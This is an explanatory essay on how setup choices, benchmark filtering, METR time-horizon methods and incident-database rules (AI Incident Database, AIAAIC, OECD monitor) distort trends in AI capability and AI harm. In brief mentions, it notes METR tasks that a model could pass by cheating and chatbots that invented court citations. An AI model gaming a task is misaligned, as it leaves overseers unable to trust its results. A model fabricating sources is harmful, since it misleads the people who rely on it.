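Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of interactive environments, can depend a lot on the setup. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), humans could solve every environment and the leading AI models scored below 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, according to a statement from ARC Prize that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). ARC Prize verified the result, but the run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and the model scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

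The choice of setup also changes which model is ahead. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, almost 9 points above Astra's standard score but 21 points below Astra's adapted score.

A standard setup makes models comparable, but it may understate the ability of a model whose developer trained it to work with particular tools. An adapted setup better shows what customers can achieve with the model if they use the same tools. Forecasters run into difficulty when they combine the two kinds of score on one graph.

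### How a line through records turns choices into progress

A graph of the best published score at each date can only rise or stay flat. It therefore keeps a score inflated by luck until another model beats it, and omits any score that bad luck pushed below the record.

The record score on a leaderboard can keep rising even when models aren't improving. Suppose developers release ten equally good models every year, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the record will be 15 points above the models' true rating after one year, 19 points after two years and 22 after five.

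The error is less serious when models are improving. If the true trend is a straight line, and developers release models at a steady rate with the same amount of random error in their scores, the record soon settles at a roughly constant height above the trend. The level is then too high but the slope is right, as it is for counts when the inclusion probability is constant.

Suppose companies privately test several equally good variants of a model and publish only the best score, and each score has a standard error of 10 points. If they always test 27 variants, published scores will be about 20 points too high on average, but the slope of the trend will be unaffected. If they tested one variant at the start of a two-year period and 27 at the end, published scores would rise about 10 points a year faster than the models improved. This extra growth can't continue for long, because doubling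 the number of variants from 27 to 54 would add only about 3 points. Extrapolating it would therefore exaggerate progress even if companies kept testing more variants.

Private testing can also make records arrive in quick succession. Google took first place on Arena on 14 November 2024, OpenAI took it on 20 November, and Google regained it with another model the next day. Singh and colleagues argue that no company could have developed a new model that quickly, and that Google had probably been testing several versions at once. Counting these records as three separate advances would overstate the pace of development, even if each model's rating was accurate.

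Changes in the test setup can add much more to a trend than voting error does. A line from the ARC-AGI-3 scores of March 2026, which were below 1%, to Astra's 100% in November rises by about 12 percentage points a month. A line from the same scores to Claude Fable 5.2's 79% rises by about 10 points a month. If the March scores came from the standard setup, roughly a fifth of the growth on the steeper line comes from the change in setup.

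Using each model's best available setup throughout would avoid this jump, but the bias might still vary. Percentage scores cannot exceed 100, so a better setup has less room to help as scores approach that limit. Forecasters often deal with the ceiling by converting percentages to odds, the ratio of successes to failures, before fitting a line. Astra's 70.3% becomes odds of about 2.4 to 1, but its 100% becomes infinite odds, which no line can pass through.

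## How tasks and models are chosen for capability trends

Even if every developer reported every score under the same settings, a trend in AI capability would still depend on which tasks are in the test and which models are tested. People who build benchmarks usually pick tasks with current models in mind, because a test that every model passes can't rank them. Their choices affect both the first scores and how fast scores rise afterwards.

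### Questions that current models fail

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions on subjects from mathematics to Biblical Hebrew. The organisers tried each proposed question on several leading models before any human reviewed it (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). They rejected short-answer questions that the models could solve, and kept multiple-choice questions only if the models did worse on average than random guessing. They logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this filter. Expert reviewers then cut these to the final set.

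GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the finished test, and OpenAI's o1 had the highest score on the full set, 8.0%. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the scores were low partly by design. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

To see what such a filter does, suppose there are 1,000 candidate questions. An early model always solves 500 of them, solves 200 half the time, and never solves the other 300. The organisers let it try each question once and remove the ones it gets right. That leaves the 300 it can't solve and about 100 of those it solves half the time. A later model always solves the 700 questions that the early model could solve at least sometimes, and half of the remaining 300.

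| | All 1,000 questions | The 400 that pass the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Early model, filter run | 60% | 0% |
| Early model, tested again | 60% | 12.5% |
| Later model | 85% | 62.5% |
| Rise from the retest | 25 points | 50 points |

The filter cuts the early model's score from 60% to 12.5% and doubles the later rise in scores. Converting scores to odds doesn't remove the effect, because the odds of a correct answer grow 3.8-fold on the full set and 11.7-fold on the filtered set.

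The early model's rise from 0% to 12.5% is regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one when luck played a part in it. Another model that also solved 60% of the full set would score about 60% on the filtered questions if its successes were unrelated to the early model's. A chart would then show a large jump between two equally good models. Real models share many strengths, so the jump would be smaller in practice.

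Regression to the mean probably explains little of the rise on Humanity's Last Exam. Phan and colleagues attribute the first scores above zero, which were only a few points, to noise in the models' answers, and warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. The lower starting point created by rejecting questions that models could answer matters more. Scores on a fair sample of expert questions would have started higher and risen less, but measuring the difference would require scores on the rejected questions too. Some of the rise may also come from a change in test settings that gave models tools.

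### Easy questions that some model failed

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a test at Google from questions that people find easy. They collected widely shared social-media posts about AI models making elementary mistakes, then wrote new questions of the same kinds, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries.

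This filter is much weaker than the one for Humanity's Last Exam, because it keeps a question after a single failure in 20 tries. A question that the models answer correctly 95% of the time has a 64% chance of passing, and one they answer correctly 99% of the time has an 18% chance. The first scores were therefore high, with the five best models getting 96–98% on a single try.

Kelly and colleagues then wrote variants of each question and scored models on whether they got all four versions in a family right on all four tries. The top five models averaged 85.8% on this measure. If errors fell at random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all 16 answers right for only 61% of families, so the errors must cluster in a few families. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of wrong answers.

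Selection also affected the human scores. Four people tried the original question in each family, and Kelly and colleagues dropped the family if fewer than three of them got it right. Average human accuracy was 80.3% before this filtering and 90.8% on the final set. Some of the increase is real, because the removed questions were harder or flawed. But the 90.8% comes from the same answers used to decide which questions to keep, so new testers would probably score slightly lower.

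Keeping the questions that models get wrong also tends to keep faulty questions, since a correct response is marked wrong if the official answer is wrong. After the human check, Kelly and colleagues audited the remaining 251 families and removed 115 for problems such as ambiguous wording, wrong answers or variants that changed the task. A benchmark with a less thorough audit could understate models' ability, and its scores might level off well below 100%.

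### Tasks that are easy to grade

Benchmark builders prefer tasks that software can grade. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, prohibited open-ended questions and kept answers short. This tends to make models look better, because tasks with clear answers are also the easiest to train on. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for success, so it needs a way to recognise success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, credits this kind of training with gains in coding and mathematics. Such training is harder to apply to work like choosing a new research direction.

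The same article describes two tests that required more judgement, both run by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results show a gap in ability at one date. To show that progress is slower on such tasks, METR would have to repeat the tests with later models.

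### When a benchmark wears out

Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years: the best models score so close to the maximum that the test can't distinguish between them. Phan and colleagues built Humanity's Last Exam because leading models were scoring above 90% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

Replacing a saturated benchmark breaks any trend based on average scores. If an analyst averages five benchmarks on which the best model scores 95%, 70%, 50%, 40% and 20%, the result is 55%. Replacing the first benchmark with a new one on which the same model scores 5% lowers the average to 37%, although the model hasn't changed.

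Dropping saturated benchmarks removes the tests on which models improved fastest, so the average rate of progress on the rest looks too slow. Builders of replacement benchmarks often filter out questions that current models can answer, which makes progress look too fast. The net effect depends on how often analysts replace benchmarks and how strictly builders filter the new ones.

### METR's time horizons

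METR avoids percentage scores by measuring progress in human working time, an approach its researchers introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert takes on tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the horizon is not how long the model works.

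METR first estimates how long each task takes a person. According to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, about four software engineers usually attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it had no valid measurement and used an expert's figure instead. It then runs the AI model six times on every task and fits a curve:

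ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the probability that the model succeeds, *t* is the human time, α reflects the model's ability, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At *p* = 50% the left side is zero, so

50% time horizon = 2^(α/β)

At 80% the left side is 1.39, so the horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β). If β is 0.6, for example, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

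METR's tasks mostly cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that these tasks are much cleaner than real work, because each is self-contained and software can score the result. METR also found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when software scored it. The human testers resembled new hires or freelancers, so someone already familiar with a project would probably finish faster than METR's figures suggest.

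### The models and tasks behind the doubling time

METR doesn't claim that its list includes all of the most capable models. It has limited capacity, gives priority to models it needs to assess for risks from autonomous AI, and publishes some results long after a model's release. After its May 2026 update, the list still had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. As with a top-N list, these gaps matter mainly if the missing models would have set a record.

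In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, raising the total from 170 to 228 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Many of the changes fixed confusing instructions, scoring errors, or tasks that a model could pass by cheating. METR re-measured only 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, some needed substantial changes to the software that connects them to the tasks, and some were far from the frontier when released.

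| Models released since | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (3.6× a year) | 196 days, using old figures for models before 2023 |
| 2023 | 165 days (4.6× a year) | 131 days (6.9× a year) |
| 2024 | 109 days (10× a year) | 89 days (17× a year) |

The start date matters more than the change of tasks. On the revised tasks, the trend from 2024 shows growth of 17 times a year, compared with 3.6 times for the trend from 2019. Different start dates also explain why descriptions of the same chart disagree. METR's original headline figure was a doubling about every seven months, while Newsroom America gives four months, which matches the trend since 2023. A later start gives more weight to current conditions, but it leaves fewer models, which makes the slope less certain.

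METR's new tasks shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth because they lowered time horizons near the start of the trend and raised them near the end. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35%, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for choosing them. It also notes that the new doubling time lies within the confidence interval of the old estimate. But that interval describes the variation expected from a completely new set of tasks, and most tasks were the same in both versions.

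Time horizons estimated from other sets of tasks grow at similar rates but differ in level. *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems and finds a doubling about every five months. It puts GPT-4 at 24 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 at 38 hours, compared with METR's estimates of about 4 minutes and 12 hours. *BRIDGE* (2026) infers human times from how well models do on a task and finds a doubling about every six months. The similar growth rates make it less likely that METR's exponential trend results from its particular choice of tasks, although all these studies use tasks with clear answers.

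### Errors in the human times

METR introduces selection by counting only successful human attempts when it estimates how long a task takes. People who gave up would probably have needed longer than those who finished, so the average understates the time required. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%.

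The doubling time hardly changes, because raising every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the slope. Even raising the oldest model's horizon by 28% and the newest's by 47% would add only a fifth of a doubling over the whole period. In every variation that ErnestScribbler tried, the doubling time changed by less than 10%.

If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers, a bias ErnestScribbler couldn't test for, the long tasks would look shorter than they are. The horizons of recent models depend mostly on long tasks, so they would be too low, and the true growth would be faster than METR reports.

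Random errors in the human task times have the opposite effect. A research note from METR (2026) explains that they tend to inflate the 50% horizons of the most capable models, which are near the limit of the task set. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, though anything from no reduction to 60% is possible. A 30% cut would remove about half a doubling from the newest models' horizons and leave older models' horizons unchanged, lengthening the doubling time slightly.

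### What critics dispute

*How to game the METR plot* objects that very few tasks determined the horizons of the best models, and counts 14 samples in the range that mattered most. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take one to two hours, but METR put its horizon at 59 minutes because the model failed every two-to-four-hour task, which lowered the fitted curve.

METR's revision partly addresses this by raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But METR had measured how long humans take on only 5 of those 31, and models soon became too capable for the new set as well. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, considers the benchmark nearly saturated. In May, METR warned that measurements above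 16 hours were unreliable.

Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal steps on METR's scale represent equal progress. They reanalysed 26 AI models, assuming only that tasks get harder for AI as they take humans longer, not that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of time. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

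This probably exaggerates progress in the period when the best models were passing through that range. It can't explain the later growth, from a record of about one hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 a year later, because all of that growth was above the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that several growth curves fit the measurements about equally well. METR replies that an exponential fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and that it has seen no sign of a slowdown. But curves that fit the earlier models similarly often differ most at the latest models, whose time horizons are the least certain.

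*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* also disputes the 80% horizons. METR's figure roughly describes a task of average difficulty for its length. A model is less likely to succeed at a task picked at random, because unusually hard tasks lower the average chance of success more than easy ones raise it. The 80% horizon for a random task would be about ten times shorter. The two definitions agree at 50%, so the dispute doesn't affect the headline trend.

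Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people who share the graph often suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR warns that its time horizons don't show how much of a job AI can do. In follow-up work, it found similar exponential growth in other fields, but with very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. This supports using the trend to judge the pace of progress more than the level of ability, but researchers can only measure horizons in fields with gradable tasks.

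METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The new tasks could alter the slope of the trend, as new tasks did in January, and the longest tasks are also the hardest to time with human testers.

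### Combining benchmarks into one index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single scale of general capability. It uses item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates test takers' ability and question difficulty together. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that gives a model's expected score at each level of the index. The steeper the curve, the faster the benchmark saturates and the narrower the range of capability over which it can separate models.

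The index can include models that haven't been tested on every benchmark. If one model has been tested on benchmarks A and B and another on B and C, their results on B link A and C, much as Arena can compare models that were never matched against each other. GPT-5 mini at its medium setting has an index value of about 142. It scored 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 19% on FrontierMath, which is much harder. An older model that scored well on OTIS Mock AIME but was never tested on FrontierMath can still be placed on the scale.

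The index doesn't fall when a harder benchmark replaces a saturated one, because the fitted curve accounts for the difficulty. The method also corrects for much of the effect of filtering. A benchmark filtered against current models gets a curve that starts low, so the index attributes the low scores to the test's difficulty. The correction is incomplete if the filter lowers the scores of the models it was run on more than those of equally capable models.

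Combining a model's benchmark results into a single index assumes that one underlying ability accounts for all of them. A model that is excellent at coding but weak at reading images will get a different index value depending on which tests it has taken. If developers mostly publish results on tests that suit their models, the other scores will be missing not at random, and the index will be too high for those models.

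The index's units have no meaning outside it, whereas METR's units are hours of human work. Nguyen and Fithian describe this as the trade-off for combining so many benchmarks. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that neither kind of measure is an interval scale, on which each additional unit means the same amount of improvement. Stretching one part of a scale can turn steady growth into accelerating growth without changing the order of the models. Forecasters can therefore be more confident about which of two models is better than about whether progress is speeding up.

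## Media coverage and what AI incident databases record

Data on the harm AI does come mostly from news stories, so they depend on what journalists choose to cover, much as data on what AI can do depend on which tests people choose to run. People or software then turn the stories into database entries, following rules that differ between databases and have changed over time. The number of incidents recorded in a year therefore depends on journalists' choices and the databases' rules as well as on how much harm occurred.

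### The AI Incident Database

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database. By about May 2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Most of these contributors submit articles they happened to read, though some search for cases with keyword alerts.

Human editors then decide whether the report describes an incident. Atherton and McGregor (2026) set out the current rules in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, whose second version came out on 1 October. A case must pass five tests:

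- The report describes a specific event, not a general risk or trend.
- An AI system played a part, even if nobody knows which one.
- Without the system, the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way.
- Somebody suffered harm or came close to it.
- At least one source supports the main facts.

A near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. Editors can record a case where a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but they usually leave out one where the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. They also leave out benchmark failures, routine outages and chatbot errors that nobody relied on. They record allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

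Other rules determine how many incidents editors record for a story. Editors attach a later lawsuit or official investigation to the existing record. If the same system causes similar harm again in a similar way, they may file the new event as a "variant" of the first. But the new version of the guide lets editors create separate records for a disinformation campaign and a notable episode within it.

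The AI Incident Database describes its criteria as adaptive, with a growing set of rules. In 2024 its editors wrote that they included harms spread across society, such as recommendation algorithms that amplify misinformation (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*). Under the October 2026 guide, a study that reports a pattern without identifying particular cases goes into a separate category called issues. Some harms that editors would have counted in 2024 may therefore not count now, and a chart of yearly totals combines cases accepted under different rules.

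### AIAAIC

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is a separate curated list. Anyone can suggest a case, and a reviewer checks it before publication. Agarwal and Nene (2025) compared it with the AI Incident Database in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*. In May 2024 AIAAIC had 905 entries and the AI Incident Database had 657.

AIAAIC's scope is wider because it covers automation in general and includes controversies in which it isn't clear that anyone was harmed. Its entries include Adobe's use of a competitor's images to train an image generator, and scientific journals that published papers with AI-written introductions. AIAAIC defines an incident as an event that "becomes public", and the AI Incident Database's guide limits the database to publicly documented allegations, so both have written rules that exclude events that weren't made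 public.

Case numbers are a poor guide to the size of either list. AIAAIC's numbering had already reached 1449 when the list held 905 entries.

### The OECD's monitor

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly high-income countries, collects cases automatically. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps:

1. Event Registry, a news-tracking company, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same happening into an "event". The monitor takes the events that involve AI, about 1,000 a day.
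2. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini discards events that seem unrelated to harm. The larger GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, where harm occurred, hazards, where it plausibly could, and unrelated events.
3. The same models classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label among its articles.
4. Another model, o3-mini, compares the event with the ten most similar entries and decides whether to merge it with one of them.

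The monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards when Mengesha and colleagues counted them, compared with 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database.

Automatic intake doesn't depend on volunteers, but it makes mistakes that a human editor would probably catch. In May 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had an incident entry for a system that had reduced motorcycle accidents in Brazil, with a machine-written explanation that reducing harm fits the definition of an incident. The monitor also had a single entry for 5.7 billion attempted cyberattacks on Argentina in 2025. The AI Incident Database's editors would probably reject an entry like that because nobody can break the total down into identifiable events.

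The monitor adds new articles to an entry for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. If a death linked to a chatbot makes the news when it happens, again when the family sues, and again when the company settles, the monitor could list it three times unless o3-mini links the reports. The AI Incident Database's editors would keep a single record. Publicity can therefore raise the monitor's count in two ways, because a famous case is more likely to be included and more likely to be listed more than once.

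Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases involving chatbots and self-harm and found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

### The break in the OECD's series

The OECD introduced this method in November 2024, replacing older machine-learning techniques for identifying incidents. Classifiers differ in how likely they are to include an incident, so the switch alone could cause a jump in the series at that point. If the old classifier had found half of the qualifying events and the new one three quarters, recorded incidents would have risen by 50% with no change in actual harm.

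The OECD is now reclassifying its older entries with the new method. If it reclassifies only events that the old classifier accepted, the new models can remove false alarms from the earlier years but can't restore events that the old classifier missed. The early totals would then be too low compared with the recent ones, and growth would look too fast. Running the new models on all of Event Registry's older AI events would avoid this, but the OECD says it is re-annotating "historical incidents and hazards", which suggests that it is reclassifying only the accepted events.

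Until this work is finished, the safest comparisons are between months on the same side of November 2024. Replacing GPT-4o with a newer model would create another break.

### Six stages between a harm and a database entry

The six filters that Mengesha and colleagues describe are successive stages, so the inclusion probability is the product of six chances, each one measured among the harms that passed the stages before:

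*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅ × *p*₆

If the chance at every stage is 50%, the database will hold one harm in 64, or about 1.6%.

The chance that an incident database includes a harm varies greatly by kind. Mengesha and colleagues rate some kinds as more likely to be included than others but don't give numbers for each stage, so the percentages below are invented to show how the differences build up.

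| Stage | What has to happen | Viral chatbot failure | Unfair hiring system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Somebody notices the harm | 95% | 20% |
| Attribution | Somebody recognises it as an AI failure | 95% | 30% |
| Recording | A record of the harm exists and survives | 95% | 50% |
| Disclosure and reporting | The record reaches a person who reports it | 90% | 10% |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | 80% | 30% |
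| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | 95% | 70% |
| All six | | 59% | 0.06% |

In the first case, a company's chatbot insults a customer. The customer notices at once, knows a chatbot did it, and posts a screenshot as evidence. The post goes viral, journalists write about it, and the company apologises publicly.

In the second case, an employer's software gives lower scores to applicants from certain neighbourhoods. A rejected applicant sees only the rejection and can't compare it with other applicants' results. The employer holds the records and has no reason to publish them. If a researcher later finds the pattern in the statistics, the AI Incident Database's editors may file the study as an issue because the study doesn't identify a particular case.

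With these figures, the chatbot failure is about 930 times as likely as the unfair rejection to enter the database. In a year with ten such failures and 10,000 unfair rejections, the database would hold about six of each. The people who run the database control only the last two stages. Even if they captured and accepted every report, an unfair rejection would have only a 0.3% chance of being included.

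The AI Incident Database does include some hiring cases. Incident 37 concerns an Amazon recruiting tool that ranked female applicants lower, which several news outlets covered in 2018. Amazon is well known, and a small employer with similar software would probably have attracted much less attention.

### What journalists and submitters choose

In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied 962 incidents and 4,743 reports from the AI Incident Database. They conclude that its contents don't represent the type or frequency of AI harms worldwide. They draw on earlier research into media coverage to argue that news outlets favour surprising or controversial events. Contributors also submit only a very small fraction of the cases that reach the news. Nobody has a complete list of AI harms, so the size of the bias can't be measured.

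The number of reports attached to an incident ranges from 1 to 58, and it seems to reflect submitters' effort as well as publicity. Richards and colleagues found that a single prolific submitter often supplies many of the reports on an incident. One such submitter said they stopped looking when new articles added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time.

Agarwal and Nene found that four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents in the database in May 2024. One of them, Daniel Atherton, who co-wrote the editors' guide, had submitted 23%. Another 25 came from AIAAIC, so the two lists aren't independent. A small team of editors submitted many of the reports, and Richards and colleagues suspect this explains why the database has seven incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire by sound.

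With so few submitters, the totals can depend on how much time those people have. Three research teams downloaded the database or counted its incidents on different dates. It grew by 64 incidents between 5 May and 1 August 2024, about 0.7 a day, and by 241 between then and 10 March 2025, about 1.1 a day. Harm may have grown by half within a few months, but the editors may also have worked faster or added more old cases.

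Tesla and Facebook appeared most often as operators of the AI system involved, with 39 and 36 incidents, about 6% each. Google had 28, Amazon 21 and OpenAI 20. This ranking doesn't show that Tesla and Facebook run the most harmful systems, because both have very large numbers of users and journalists know that readers recognise their names. Car crashes are also hard to miss and usually leave an official record, so they pass the early stages more easily than most harms.

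Counts of AI harm to workers depend heavily on the choice of database. In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) found 600 entries affecting workers in the OECD's monitor for the United States alone between January 2023 and August 2024, but only 57 labour-related incidents among the AI Incident Database's 721 from all years and countries. Much of this gap probably comes from different methods of selecting cases. The OECD's software applied its "workers" tag automatically, and 35% of the tagged entries concerned future threats. Ledford checked the AI Incident Database's cases by hand and excluded speculative harms.

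The monitor's worker entries were concentrated in arts and entertainment. Ledford notes that the Hollywood strikes received heavy coverage, and that how much coverage an industry gets doesn't reflect how exposed it is to harm from AI. Ledford concludes that neither database is detailed or reliable enough to support comprehensive policy on protecting workers.

### Two drifts in opposite directions

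A preference for famous companies and dramatic events distorts the recorded growth rate of a given kind of harm only if the preference changes over time. Trout and colleagues' report on insuring AI agents gave two reasons to expect such a change, but they would have opposite effects.

Growing interest in AI is one reason that databases record more incidents. More journalists cover the subject, and more victims, lawyers and police officers learn to recognise AI as a cause. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024), a study of the AI Incident Database by three business students, found a large increase in reports about ChatGPT in 2023, the year after its release, and increases in reports about deepfakes and image generators. Incidents surely became more common, because millions of people had started using these tools, but journalists also became more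 interested in them at the same time.

Failures also stop being news once they become routine. Chen and colleagues found that robot accidents were among the most prominent cases from 2015 to 2018, and that coverage of them then declined significantly. They attribute this to a shift in journalists' focus, although the reports alone can't rule out that robot accidents became rarer. TIME found that reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination by AI decreased in 2025. The number of people using ChatGPT each week nearly tripled that year, so lost novelty is a more likely explanation than a fall in misinformation.

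The AI Incident Database's rules add to this second drift, because editors can record repeated failures of one system as variants of an old incident. They have a practical reason to do so, since a chatbot with millions of users can give false information to thousands of them even if it rarely makes mistakes, as Paeth and colleagues point out.

In the extreme case, the number of recorded incidents does not depend on how often the harm occurs. Suppose newspapers run about 50 stories a year about lawyers who file court documents citing cases invented by a chatbot. A database built from these stories will show about the same number of incidents each year whether lawyers file 100 such documents or 10,000.

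The two drifts can also follow one another. Suppose a harm starts at 1,000 cases a year and grows by 30% a year for four years. Its inclusion probability is 1% in the first year, rises to 4% and then 6% as journalists become interested, and falls to 3% and then 1.5% as they lose interest. The database would record 10, 52, 101, 66 and 43 cases. A forecaster would see a peak in the third year, although the annual number of cases nearly tripled over the whole period.

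The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) divides the entries in the OECD's own data into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It finds that some themes take up a growing share of coverage, some a declining share, and some come and go. A theme's share can decline while its number of entries rises, if the total rises faster. For example, if privacy cases rose from 100 out of 1,000 entries to 120 out of 2,000, their share would fall from 10% to 6%.

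The OECD also divides incidents by the total number of AI news events. This removes some of the effect of growing interest in AI, which raises both numbers. The monitor's website stated in May 2026 that incidents had fallen as a share of AI news, and a talk by the OECD team described the share as stable. But the share also falls when companies announce more products, and it can't correct for routine failures no longer being reported. Nor does it measure the rate of harm per use of AI.

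### Recorded incidents by year

Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, an increase of 55%. The annual total was below 100 before 2022, according to the trade site AI News. The monthly count in the OECD's monitor reached 435 at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*.

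These totals are useful as minimums. Mengesha and colleagues argue that even a database that counts some incidents more than once probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because so many incidents go unreported. A single well-documented case is also enough to show that a kind of harm exists.

The totals don't show how fast harm is growing. An increase in the inclusion probability from 2% to 3.1% would produce the whole 55% rise with no additional harm. If that increase were spread evenly over the six stages, the chance of passing each one would need to rise by less than 8%, for example from 50% to about 54%. Harm from AI probably increased in 2025, because many more people were using it, but it could have grown much more slowly than 55%, or faster if news outlets were covering a smaller share of routine failures.

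The AI Incident Database took in fewer reports in 2022, which Chen and colleagues attribute to a limitation in data collection. Any trend that starts in 2022 therefore starts too low and rises too steeply, which is a reason for caution about TIME's finding that reports of malicious use of AI have grown eightfold since that year.

Both databases show an increase, but this is only weak confirmation because they rely on many of the same news stories. A change in journalists' interest would affect both.

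### The databases' defence

The people who run these databases don't claim to measure how often AI causes harm. Paeth and colleagues write that the AI Incident Database is meant to make repeat incidents less likely, and that it is modeled partly on the CVE Program, a shared catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Chen and colleagues warn on the database's own blog that nobody can extrapolate the total number of incidents from it. The OECD's *AI Incidents* calls media reports a starting point and a "reality check" on its definitions, since many incidents never become public.

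This is a good defence for the AI Incident Database, because an engineer who wants to avoid a failure needs a well-documented example of it, not a count. A preference for surprising cases may also help, because new kinds of failure enter the database sooner. The defence is weaker for the OECD, which expects its monitor to show patterns of risk over time and displays a chart of incidents at the top of its website.

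The AI Incident Database may not achieve its purpose, because news articles seldom contain enough technical detail for engineers to learn from, and few companies supply that detail. Richards and colleagues examined 163 reports that its editors had tagged as responses to incidents and found only 5 official responses from a developer or operator. They consider the database more valuable as a record of how companies, victims and lawmakers react when AI causes harm.

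Others treat the totals as a trend regardless of their purpose. Stanford HAI refers to "documented" incidents, and its *AI Index Report 2026* acknowledges persistent gaps in measurement. Help Net Security omits this caution and attributes the increase to the spread of AI systems. AI systems are more widespread, but the same increase could have come from more journalists writing about them.

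## English-language sources and gaps between countries

The AI Incident Database relies mainly on English-language news stories, and Epoch AI's staff find many models through English-language papers and announcements. As a result, a harm in Croatia or a model from Shenzhen can meet all of a dataset's written criteria and still be missing because the staff never came across it.

### Languages in the incident databases

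Until August 2022, every report in the AI Incident Database was in English. That month McGregor and Varela (2022), in *Multilingual Incident Reporting*, announced that the database would accept reports in 133 languages and translate them by machine. In a copy of the database made in March 2025, Richards and colleagues found that the reports still came almost exclusively from English-language media. In Agarwal and Nene's count from May 2024, the eight most common sources were all British or American, led by the *Guardian* with 143 reports, *The Verge* with 95 and the *New York Times* with 94.

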